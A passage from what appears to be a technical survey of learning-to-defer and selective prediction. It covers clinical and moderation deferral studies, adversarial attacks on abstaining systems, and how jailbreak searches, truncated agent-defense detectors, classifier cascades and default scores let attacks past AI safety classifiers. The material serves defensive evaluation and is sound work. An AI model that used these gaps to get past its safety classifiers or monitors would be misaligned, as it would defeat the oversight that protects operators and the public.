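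### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

A confidence threshold defers the cases that the AI is most likely to get wrong, whether or not the reviewer would do better. The invented example below has two equally common types of scan, and the AI can defer only one type.

| Type of scan | AI error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 30% | 35% |
| Unusual anatomy | 12% | 3% |

A confidence threshold would defer the blurred images and give a team risk of 23.5%, which is worse than the AI's 21% on its own. Deferring the scans with unusual anatomy instead gives a team risk of 16.5%.

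If only accuracy matters, the optimal rule is to defer case x when

P(human is right | x) > P(AI is right | x).

The human's advantage must also outweigh any time or money the review takes. With a fixed review budget, the system should defer cases starting with those where the advantage is largest, and continue until the budget runs out.

Learning to defer tries to learn this rule from data by adding a second model, the rejector, which decides who handles each case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rejector based on estimates of the human's accuracy minimises team risk only if those estimates distinguish the cases where the human is better from those where the AI is. Estimates that are right on average aren't enough. In the example above, the human is right 81% of the time overall, and a rejector that used this figure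 for every scan would defer exactly the wrong ones.

The human may also have information that the rejector lacks. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of a group of similar X-rays. A doctor who has the patients' records is right 95% of the time on the half with informative records and 60% of the time on the rest. The doctor's average is 77.5%, so a rejector that sees only the X-rays will never defer these cases. If it could tell which records were informative, it could defer those cases and raise the team's accuracy to 87.5%. Better training can't close this gap unless the rejector gets some of the missing information.

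Training the AI first and the rejector afterwards can also fail to produce the best team. Suppose there are two equally common types of case, and the AI is too simple to learn more than one of two rules. The human is right on 70% of type 1 cases and all type 2 cases.

| AI's rule | Type 1 accuracy | Type 2 accuracy | AI alone | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
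| Specialised | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

A developer who trains the AI for its own accuracy will get the general rule. The specialised rule is better for the team because the human takes every type 2 case, so the AI's mistakes on them no longer matter.

To find such combinations, developers can train the AI m and the rejector r together by minimising

E[1{m(X) ≠ Y}·1{r(X) = 0} + 1{H ≠ Y}·1{r(X) = 1}],

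where Y is the right answer, H is the human's answer, and r(X) = 1 means that the system defers. This is team risk again, written case by case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that the problem is hard even when both the AI and the rejector only have to draw a straight line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, between two groups of cases. Even if some pair of lines makes no errors at all, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair with an error rate clearly below 50%, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

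Developers can handle this in two ways. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, which standard software can solve exactly for moderately sized datasets. For larger ones, they designed a smooth substitute for the team's error that ordinary training methods can minimise. This performed well against earlier methods on a range of datasets but isn't guaranteed to find the best pair in general.

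A better rule can also reduce the number of deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of the AI's uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69% for the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

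### Estimates from past human decisions

Training and evaluating these systems requires human answers to compare with the AI's. Most studies use decisions people made before an AI was choosing their cases. Because those decisions include the hard cases, they can show whether the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. They can't show how people respond to a new mix of cases, a heavier or lighter workload, or knowing that the AI has deferred.

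*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated deferral with mammograms from the German screening programme. One threshold identified exams the AI was confident were normal, and another identified those it was confident were suspicious. The simulation used the AI's answer for these exams and the radiologist's original decision for the rest. The table shows results from two screening sites that the developers hadn't used for training. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

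| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share tagged normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

At the main setting, the team did better than the radiologist alone, even though the AI alone did worse than the radiologist. With more automation, specificity rose further but the gain in sensitivity disappeared.

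The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the referred exams exactly as they did when easy normal exams were mixed in. It also includes only cancers that the screening programme had detected, so cancers that both original readers missed are left out of the error rates. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that only a prospective study could show how the AI affects radiologists' decisions. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the work.

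*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are each right at every level of the AI's score. CoDoC then defers to the clinician in the score ranges where the clinician is right more often. Because cancers are rare in the data, it smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the deferral rule.

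In a British test set of 25,856 women, two readers, and sometimes a third, normally read each exam. CoDoC deferred uncertain exams to this process, which raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity and cut human reads per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. In an American test set with a single reader, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% and sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, with fewer than half as many reads. That set had only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means one missed cancer.

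Deferral didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial AI systems that choose which patients in Bangladesh need a laboratory test for tuberculosis. At similar sensitivity, deferring some X-rays to radiologists raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5 percentage points but didn't significantly improve the two strongest. To check whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers let the rule defer cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted the ranges directly to the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the two AIs alone. A rule based on the image itself might still find cases where radiologists are better, since the researchers tested only rules based on the AI's score.

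*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2025) measures the benefit of deferral on the deferred cases. If the AI's answers to those cases are available, the average benefit is a(c) − h(c), the AI's error rate minus the human's. Multiplying this by the share of cases deferred gives the change in team risk. The paper applies this approach to seven deferral methods and five datasets, and reports the most accurate method for each dataset.

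On tweets that might contain hate speech, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the cases deferred at 90% coverage, which lowers team risk by about 3 points. For chest X-rays, people's largest advantage on deferred cases was 20.9 points, at 80% coverage, which lowers team risk by about 4 points. On galaxy images, people did worse than the AI on the deferred cases at coverages below 70%. They did somewhat better at 80% and 90%, but the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

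An average benefit can also hide differences between groups. In the X-ray data, deferral at 80% coverage improved accuracy on male patients' deferred cases by 26.2 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because women may also benefit by an amount too uncertain to confirm with these data.

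When an auditor can't see what the AI would have answered on the deferred cases, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just on either side of the threshold, which should be almost equally difficult. The jump in accuracy from the AI's side to the human side estimates e(c) − q(c), the slope of team risk. A positive jump means lowering coverage slightly would reduce team risk. For one method on the hate-speech data, the jump at 90% coverage was 34.8 points, a strong sign that the system should defer more. Most of the other estimates on real data were too uncertain to be useful, partly because few cases lie close to the threshold.

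Both methods assume that deferring one case doesn't change the outcome on another. This is true of old labels, which are already fixed, but may not be true in a live system if reviewers get tired or a long run of similar cases changes their judgement.

### Radiologists working with AI

Two large studies observed radiologists using AI in breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI was a later version of the one in the German simulation. It tagged some exams as normal and warned radiologists who were about to clear an exam it had rated highly suspicious.

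Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used the AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The study wasn't randomised, because the radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between readers and for the AI's own prediction, and several alternative analyses gave similar results.

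In the simulation, radiologists accepted every one of the AI's warnings, but in practice they accepted 1,077 of 2,233, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Many of the rejected warnings may have been false alarms, so the lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily a failure.

The radiologists also remained responsible for the exams tagged as normal, which they read in 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the others. Among 154,891 such exams in the AI group, they found 20 cancers that an automatic system would have missed. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. This calculation assumes that the radiologists would make the same decisions on the remaining exams, but reading only difficult exams all day might affect their accuracy.

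The other study, a Swedish trial called MASAI, randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. Exams that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, whereas standard reading always used two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading detected 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance.

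The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work. It also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse.

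These detection rates include whatever effect the AI had on the radiologists, which the simulations left out. But at least one radiologist was responsible for every exam in both studies, so coverage was zero. The studies support using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but they don't directly test the 63% automation in the simulation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence doesn't support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

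### Moderation with a limited review budget

On a large online platform, the number of reviewers may limit deferral more tightly than any risk target. If 10,000 posts arrive every hour and moderators can check 400, the system has to decide at least 96% of the posts alone, however often it gets the hardest of those wrong.

Platforms often send moderators the posts with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin et al., 2021) compared this with sending the posts the model was least certain about. Sending the uncertain posts was consistently better in the paper's benchmark, which limited how many posts moderators could review.

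Suppose a model removes every post that is more likely than not to be toxic. If it gives one post a 98% chance of being toxic and another a 55% chance, and these probabilities are accurate, a perfect reviewer has a 2% chance of correcting a mistake on the first post and a 45% chance on the second. Reviewing the second post is more than 20 times as likely to correct a mistake. The advantage is smaller with fallible reviewers, and it can disappear if they find the same posts ambiguous as the model does.

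A fixed threshold can also create a backlog. If it sends 500 posts an hour to moderators who can check 400, after eight hours 800 posts are waiting, which is two hours of work. This could happen on a busy news day or when someone floods the queue on purpose. Harmful posts may stay visible while they wait, so a correct decision can come too late to prevent the damage, but team risk as defined above still counts it as a success.

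*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes the review queue in the deferral problem. In its model, the number of posts and the number of available reviewers change over time, and the algorithm also chooses which waiting posts the moderators see next. The best threshold can therefore depend on the length of the queue as well as on the post. Earlier models of learning to defer assume that each review has a fixed cost and produces an immediate answer.

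In this model, moderators review only posts that the algorithm has allowed onto the platform, so the algorithm gets no feedback on the posts it blocked. A platform that measured its error rate from reviewed posts alone would miss every harmless post that was blocked, and could underestimate the joint risk. Sending reviewers a small random sample of blocked posts would fix this, but would use some of the review budget.

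Reviewers may also refuse to work with a system that wastes their time. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a trial of a model that reported toxic comments to the moderators of a Reddit forum. The moderators asked for it to be shut down because too many of the reported comments were harmless. This is only an anecdote, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If 2% of comments are toxic, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will report about 67 comments in every 1,000, and 49 of those will be harmless.

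## What happens to the curve when someone chooses the inputs to defeat it?

A risk-coverage curve describes how a system performs on cases like those in its calibration set. An attacker can send other cases, and the system's errors then depend on which ones the attacker can find. A stricter threshold may not help, because the attacker may look for cases that the system gets wrong with high confidence.

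### Why certificates fail under attack

Certificates assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 different requests equally often and answers 100 of them wrongly, a risk of 1%. An attacker who finds one of those 100 can send it repeatedly, and the system will be wrong every time. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) argue that no system can avoid this if it decides which inputs to accept before seeing the new traffic. In one test, they found handwritten letters that a classifier misread and filled the test set with copies.

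Attackers can also cause errors by altering inputs. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), imperceptible changes to images sharply reduced how often a model's list of possible answers included the right one. The statistical guarantee on those lists fails when someone alters only the test images.

Attackers may try to get harmful cases accepted, but they may also try to use up reviewers' time by making the system defer harmless ones. The platform in the earlier example receives 10,000 posts an hour and can review 400. If an attacker adds 200 posts an hour that the system always defers, traffic grows by only 2%, but those posts take up half of the reviewers' time. To keep the review queue from growing, the platform has to let the system decide another 200 ordinary posts an hour without review. If those posts follow the smooth example, the system gets about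 28% of them wrong, or 56 an hour.

### Risk with a hostile share of traffic

Let π be the share of all traffic that is hostile, and let a be the share of hostile cases that the system accepts, each of which counts as an error. Ordinary cases still have coverage c and joint risk J. Out of all traffic, the system accepts (1 − π)c ordinary cases and πa hostile ones, so its selective risk is

((1 − π)J + πa) / ((1 − π)c + πa).

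The table applies this to the smooth example with π at 1%. In the third column, hostile cases are spread evenly through the confidence ranking, so a equals c. In the last column, half of the hostile cases score so high that the system accepts them at every threshold shown.

| Coverage of ordinary cases | No attack | Hostile cases spread evenly | Half of hostile cases at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
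| 70% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

When hostile cases sit at the top of the ranking, raising the threshold removes ordinary cases and keeps the hostile ones. Lowering coverage from 50% to 20% would normally cut the risk by a factor of six, but here the risk falls only from 3.5% to 2.9%. The minimum risk is about 2.5%, so no threshold would meet a 2% limit. That minimum occurs near 29% coverage, and the risk rises again at lower coverage.

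Rearranging the formula shows how much hostile traffic a system can tolerate. Selective risk stays within a limit α as long as

πa/(1 − π) ≤ (αc − J)/(1 − α).

With a 5% error limit and a = 0.5, the system can tolerate a hostile share of 0.15% at 70% coverage, 2.8% at 41% and 1.0% at 10%. The tolerance is greatest at 41% because the marginal error rate there equals the limit. Up to that point, each added group of ordinary cases brings in fewer errors than the limit allows, which leaves more room for hostile cases.

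Selective risk can also hide an attack in a large volume of ordinary traffic. If a system receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are hostile, accepting 50 of the hostile ones raises the selective risk at 50% coverage by only 0.01 percentage points. If each of those 50 responses gives someone instructions for a weapon, the operator needs to know how many hostile requests were accepted.

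### Reporting a curve for a stated attacker

Let X′ be a case after the attacker has altered it. The definitions of coverage and selective risk carry over:

- Coverage under attack: c′ = E[g(X′)]
- Selective risk under attack: R′ = E[ℓ(X′) · g(X′)] / c′

These describe traffic in which every case is hostile. An operator can combine them with the ordinary curve by replacing the two a's in the hostile-share formula with the attacked joint risk, R′c′, and the attacked coverage, c′.

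The curve means little without a description of the attacker: what they may change and by how much, whether they know the model and its confidence score, and how many attempts they get. Evaluators should set the threshold on ordinary cases, since the operator won't know which cases are hostile, and then report risk and coverage under attack at that threshold.

The attack must also target the whole system. An attack that only tries to change the answer may leave the model's confidence below the threshold, so the system abstains. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) therefore tested image classifiers with attacks that had to produce a wrong answer without triggering an abstention. For forced deferral, the measure is the share of ordinary cases that an attacker can push below the threshold.

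### The trade-off with ordinary performance

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) defines nominal error as the share of ordinary cases that a system gets wrong or abstains on, and adversarial error as the share of attacked cases that it gets wrong without abstaining. The paper proves that if a two-class classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed, enlarging the region where it abstains always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

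The proof only needs to cover the added region, where the system now abstains. This region contains ordinary cases that the system used to get right and attacked cases that it used to get wrong. The result follows largely from the definitions, because an abstention counts as a nominal error on an ordinary case but not as an adversarial error on an attacked one. It also requires some of the attacked cases to lie in the added region. If the system is highly confident on all of them, abstaining on less confident cases increases nominal error without reducing adversarial error.

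Laidlaw and Feizi had earlier quantified the trade-off for a simple rule that abstains on any input within distance m of the boundary between two answers. Let F(t) be the share of ordinary cases whose distance from the boundary is below t, counting distances for misclassified cases as negative. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, the nominal error is F(m) and the adversarial error is at most F(ε − m). For example, if ε is 8 and m is 3, the nominal error is the share of cases with distances below 3, and the adversarial error is at most the share with distances below 5.

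The trade-off applies to a given classifier, and a better one can reduce both errors. Laidlaw and Feizi did this by training a classifier and its abstention region together.

### When rejection has a cost

If an evaluation doesn't penalise a system for abstaining on altered inputs, it won't show that an attacker can force the system to defer. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found an extreme case among earlier methods for recognising handwritten digits. The system rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its accuracy was 75.5% when rejecting an altered image counted as a success. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change one-twentieth of the permitted size could make the system reject the image, so an attacker could have sent almost all of them to the reviewers.

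Chen and colleagues instead penalize rejections according to the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered image carries the same penalty as an error, and the penalty shrinks as the change grows, because large changes can make an image unreadable. For each image, the attacker picks the change that produces the largest penalty, whether from a wrong answer or a rejection. The total robust loss is the average of these penalties across images.

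Different operators will want different penalties for rejection, so Chen and colleagues also plot a curve of robust error. Each point on the curve counts a rejection as an error if the change to the input is smaller than a chosen fraction of the maximum, and counts a wrong answer as an error whatever the size of the change. If the penalty for rejection falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the change grows, the total robust loss is the area under this curve. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in earlier examples, their method cut the total robust loss by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

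Attackers can also exploit the choice of reviewer. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues altered images so that a rejector sent them to the wrong expert. The experts were simulated, and one was good at only a few categories.

| Deferral rule | No attack | Attack causing any misrouting | Attack steering cases to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
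| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The table gives the accuracy of the whole team. The robust rule loses 5.8 points on ordinary images. If all errors count equally, it is therefore worth using only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images, or 10% if they steer cases to the weak expert. These thresholds are lower if errors under attack do more harm.

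### Evidential adversarial training

The usual way to make a classifier more robust is to train it on altered inputs, which is called adversarial training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests whether this also improves the confidence ranking. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over ordinary and attacked images, with AUGRC in percent.

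| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training but had a worse AUGRC, which is only possible if it ranked its errors less well. Someone who compared only accuracy under attack would miss this.

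In the evidential method, the classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and a larger total means more confidence. Training searches for the small image changes that shift this evidence the most, then penalises the shift. In one test, removing that penalty lowered average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%.

Three of the older methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images at a 5% risk. With a perfect ranking, each could have accepted more than half. Putting Sournac and colleagues' results for these methods into the AUGRC formula implies that a right answer still outranked a wrong one at least 90% of the time, so their conclusion that confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones under attack is too strong. Coverage was low because a minority of errors had high confidence, which brought the risk to 5% after few images had been accepted.

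The main attack in these tests, AutoAttack, searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not the model is confident in its answers. An attacker who also targeted the confidence score might do more damage.

### Language models and safety classifiers

Attacks on language models change wording and context, with no natural limit on how much. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered questions and instructions to lower models' stated confidence. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, and the answers often changed too. Most of the defences they tried didn't help or made things worse. Because the attacks aimed to lower confidence, the results bear mainly on forced deferral. They tested models from the Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generations, which are now old.

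Safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for harmful content, also produce confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that one classifier did well at sorting a set of prompts that included disguised attacks, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. An operator who read that confidence as a probability could set the threshold badly wrong.

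*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested two detectors of malicious instructions on 19 bundles of attack files. Neither flagged any of the bundles, though both flagged three blatant examples. The test cut each bundle off at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so the detectors may never have received the harmful part. A low score can mean that the detector classified the input as safe or that it never received the attack.

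The share a has no fixed value when attackers keep learning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead measured how hard it was to find an attack that works. It tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them.

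| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier followed by a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which corresponds to 99.95% coverage. The ranking of the systems is less certain than it appears in the table. Even if the queries were independent, one success in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the previous generation. The queries aren't independent, because testers learn from earlier attempts.

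### Worst-case bounds

A developer can calculate a bound that holds for every change an attacker might make within a stated limit. Randomized smoothing does this by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote among the model's answers. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, no change of total size up to 0.14 can flip an answer that would win more than about 61% of the votes.

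Full smoothing, the standard method, runs the model about 2,000 times per input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of these runs with a quicker check and use calibration data to set how strict it is. On ImageNet photographs, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, while the quicker check certified 56.1% with only 51 runs per image. Running full smoothing whenever the quicker check did not certify an image raised the share certified to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

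The low-compute check has a weaker guarantee. On average over calibration sets, it approves a flipped answer for at most 5% of all inputs. Since it approves only 56.1% of inputs, up to 8.9% of the approved answers could be flipped. Both methods certify only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% of all images were both certified and correctly classified, so a fifth of the certified answers were wrong.

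The developer can also attack the calibration cases. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee holds again if the developer alters calibration and test cases in the same way. Real attackers won't follow the developer's method exactly, but Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that, with a suitable attack strength during calibration, prediction sets contained the right answer about as often as intended over a range of attack strengths during testing.

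All these bounds depend on the stated limit, so they suit a sensor reading or an image with slight interference much better than a request that someone can rewrite completely.

### Independent signals

Adding a second classifier reduces the share of attacks that get through if it catches some attacks the first misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

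Cunningham and colleagues found that an external classifier's errors were more independent of those made by a probe reading Claude's internal activations than of those made by a second external classifier. Combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more of their recorded attacks than either did alone. To save money, though, many systems run a second classifier only when the first one's score is inconclusive. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, passes on only the cases that score between two thresholds. An attack that the first classifier scores as clearly safe therefore never reaches the second.

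In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 harmful inputs that an attack had made the first rate as safe. A similar catch rate in the smooth example would cut a from 0.5 to about 0.12 and the risk at 20% coverage from 2.9% to 1.0%, ignoring any ordinary cases flagged by mistake. Adjusting the threshold alone could not do as well. But when the attacker could see inside both classifiers, 11 of 20 attacks got a safe score from both.

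Leong also found that a check can fail unnoticed if the operator limits the length of a model's output too tightly, because some language models reason before giving a score and return nothing under such a limit. At a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 inputs. One of them, o3, needed 46 tokens to score half of the harmless inputs and 117 to score half of the hostile ones. If the software replaces a missing score with a default, hostile cases may pass unchecked, so the operator should treat a missing score as a failure and defer the case.

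### Rate limits and repeated attacks

Rate limits slow the search for a working attack. At the production system's measured rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries, an attacker allowed 100 queries a day would need more than five years on average. With a thousand accounts, the same search would take two days. Rate limits also give little protection once an attack is public, since each new user needs only one query. To limit forced deferral, the operator can cap how many review slots each account uses.

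An operator can detect an attacker who repeats similar inputs by examining them together. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a method that examines a whole batch of unlabelled new cases before deciding which to accept. It looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new cases, and it rejects the cases where the two differ. This catches dense clusters of near-identical inputs that look normal one at a time. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that a guarantee of this kind is provably impossible without the unlabelled new cases.

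The guarantee limits the sum of the error rate on the new traffic and the rejection rate on ordinary cases. It doesn't directly limit the rejection rate on the new traffic, but that rate can exceed the ordinary one by at most the hostile share π. An attacker who supplies 1% of the traffic can therefore add at most one percentage point to the rejection rate. The method requires the operator to wait for a batch or to withdraw some decisions afterwards.

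### Random audits of confident cases

Reviewers normally see only deferred cases, so they don't see successful attacks that the system accepted with high confidence. As Leong points out, a safety classifier can get much worse without any error signal, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time. Monitoring the distribution of scores helps only with large changes. Leong's monitor detected 87% of the shifts it was tested on, but most of the shifted inputs were harmful prompts. If only 1% of inputs are hostile, they can change the cumulative distribution of scores by at most one percentage point, while the largest gap between two ordinary samples of 100 scores is typically about 12 points.

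The operator can instead send a random sample of accepted cases to reviewers. An attacker can't write an input to avoid this, because the selection ignores the content. In the smooth example with half of the hostile cases at the top, hostile cases make up 1% of accepted cases at 50% coverage. Reviewers would need to check 299 accepted cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hostile case.

Auditing the most confident cases more heavily makes the search easier. Among the cases accepted at 10% coverage, 4.8% are hostile and only 0.1% are ordinary errors, so 61 checks are enough. One or two errors in such a sample would be a strong warning. The operator still has to sample less confident cases at a known rate, in case attackers target those instead, and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates when estimating overall risk.

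Because the sample comes from live traffic, the estimate includes hostile cases in their actual proportion. A Clopper–Pearson bound from a simple random sample is valid for the period it covers, even if the traffic doesn't resemble the old calibration data. The bound doesn't apply to the next period, when the attacker may try something else.

Audits work best against repeated attacks. If reviewers check 1% of accepted cases, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one attempt by an attacker who uses the same trick 300 times, but they would miss a single attempt 99% of the time. They also have to recognise the harm, which may be hard if the attacker has disguised it. On the platform with 10,000 posts an hour, checking 1% of the 9,600 accepted posts would take 96 of the 400 available reviews, leaving 304 for deferred posts.

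## How does the shape of a safety–usefulness front set the amount of autonomy?

If we measure usefulness by coverage and harm by joint risk, a system's front is the curve of joint risk against coverage. Its slope at any point is the marginal error rate. How much autonomy the system gets depends on the shape of this curve and the rule the operator uses to pick a point on it.

### Three rules for picking a point

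The operator can choose among three rules:

- Limit selective risk, and raise coverage as far as the limit allows.
- Set a budget for joint risk, and raise coverage until the system has used it up.
- Set a price per error, and raise coverage until the marginal error rate reaches the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error.

On the smooth example, a 2.5% selective-risk limit, a 1.25% joint-risk budget, and treating a deferral as 7.5% as bad as an error each lead to 50% coverage. On other fronts, the same settings give very different results. Every invented front below has a 10% error rate at full coverage.

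| Front | Marginal error rate | Coverage with selective-risk limit | Coverage with joint-risk budget | Coverage with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth example | 0.3u² | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flat, then steep | 0.9u⁸ | 84% | 79% | 73% |
| Steep from the start | rises evenly from 5% to 15% | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| Kinked | 4% up to 90% coverage, then 64% | 0% | 31% | 90% |
| Straight | 10% throughout | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

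On the front that is flat and then steep, the selective-risk limit allows the most coverage, and the last cases it admits have an error rate of 22.5%.

The price rule works well for the kinked front, which belongs to the flat-start system from the comparison of areas. Any ratio between 4% and 64% gives 90% coverage, so the operator doesn't need to know the ratio precisely. The joint-risk budget limits coverage to 31%, even though the next cases are no riskier than the ones already accepted.

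On the straight front, setting the limit or the price at 10% or more gives full coverage, and setting it lower gives none. Only the budget allows partial coverage, and the choice of which cases to automate is then arbitrary because the ranking contains no information.

The effect of a small change in each setting follows from the slope of the curve. With e for the marginal error rate, e′ for its slope and R for selective risk, a small increase in the setting raises coverage c at these rates:

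selective-risk limit: c/(e − R); joint-risk budget: 1/e; price ratio: 1/e′.

At 50% coverage in the smooth example, loosening the setting by 0.1 percentage points adds about 1.0 point of coverage under the limit, 1.3 points under the budget and 0.3 points under the price. On a straight front, e equals R and e′ is zero, so the rates for the limit and the price are infinite and coverage jumps under both.

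### The prices that language models apply

An operator who lets a language model decide when to escalate accepts whatever trade-off the model makes between acting and escalating. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this trade-off for eight models. Each model predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple predictor on similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

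If an escalation has loss cₗ and an error has loss c_w, the model should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − cₗ/c_w. This is Chow's rule when a correct answer has zero loss. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for GPT-5 nano. If these are optimal thresholds, an error is about 2 times as bad as an escalation for GPT-5 mini and 11 times as bad for GPT-5 nano. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100%, which means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

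Some models made better decisions when told how much worse an error was than an escalation. When an error counted as four times as bad, GPT-5 mini chose the option with the lower expected loss 64.7% of the time without being told the weighting and 75.8% of the time when told. More reasoning raised this to 87.1%. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to write out the expected losses got almost every decision right, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But the prompt gave it the accuracy figure, so the task was mostly arithmetic. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time.

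### Points in a dent

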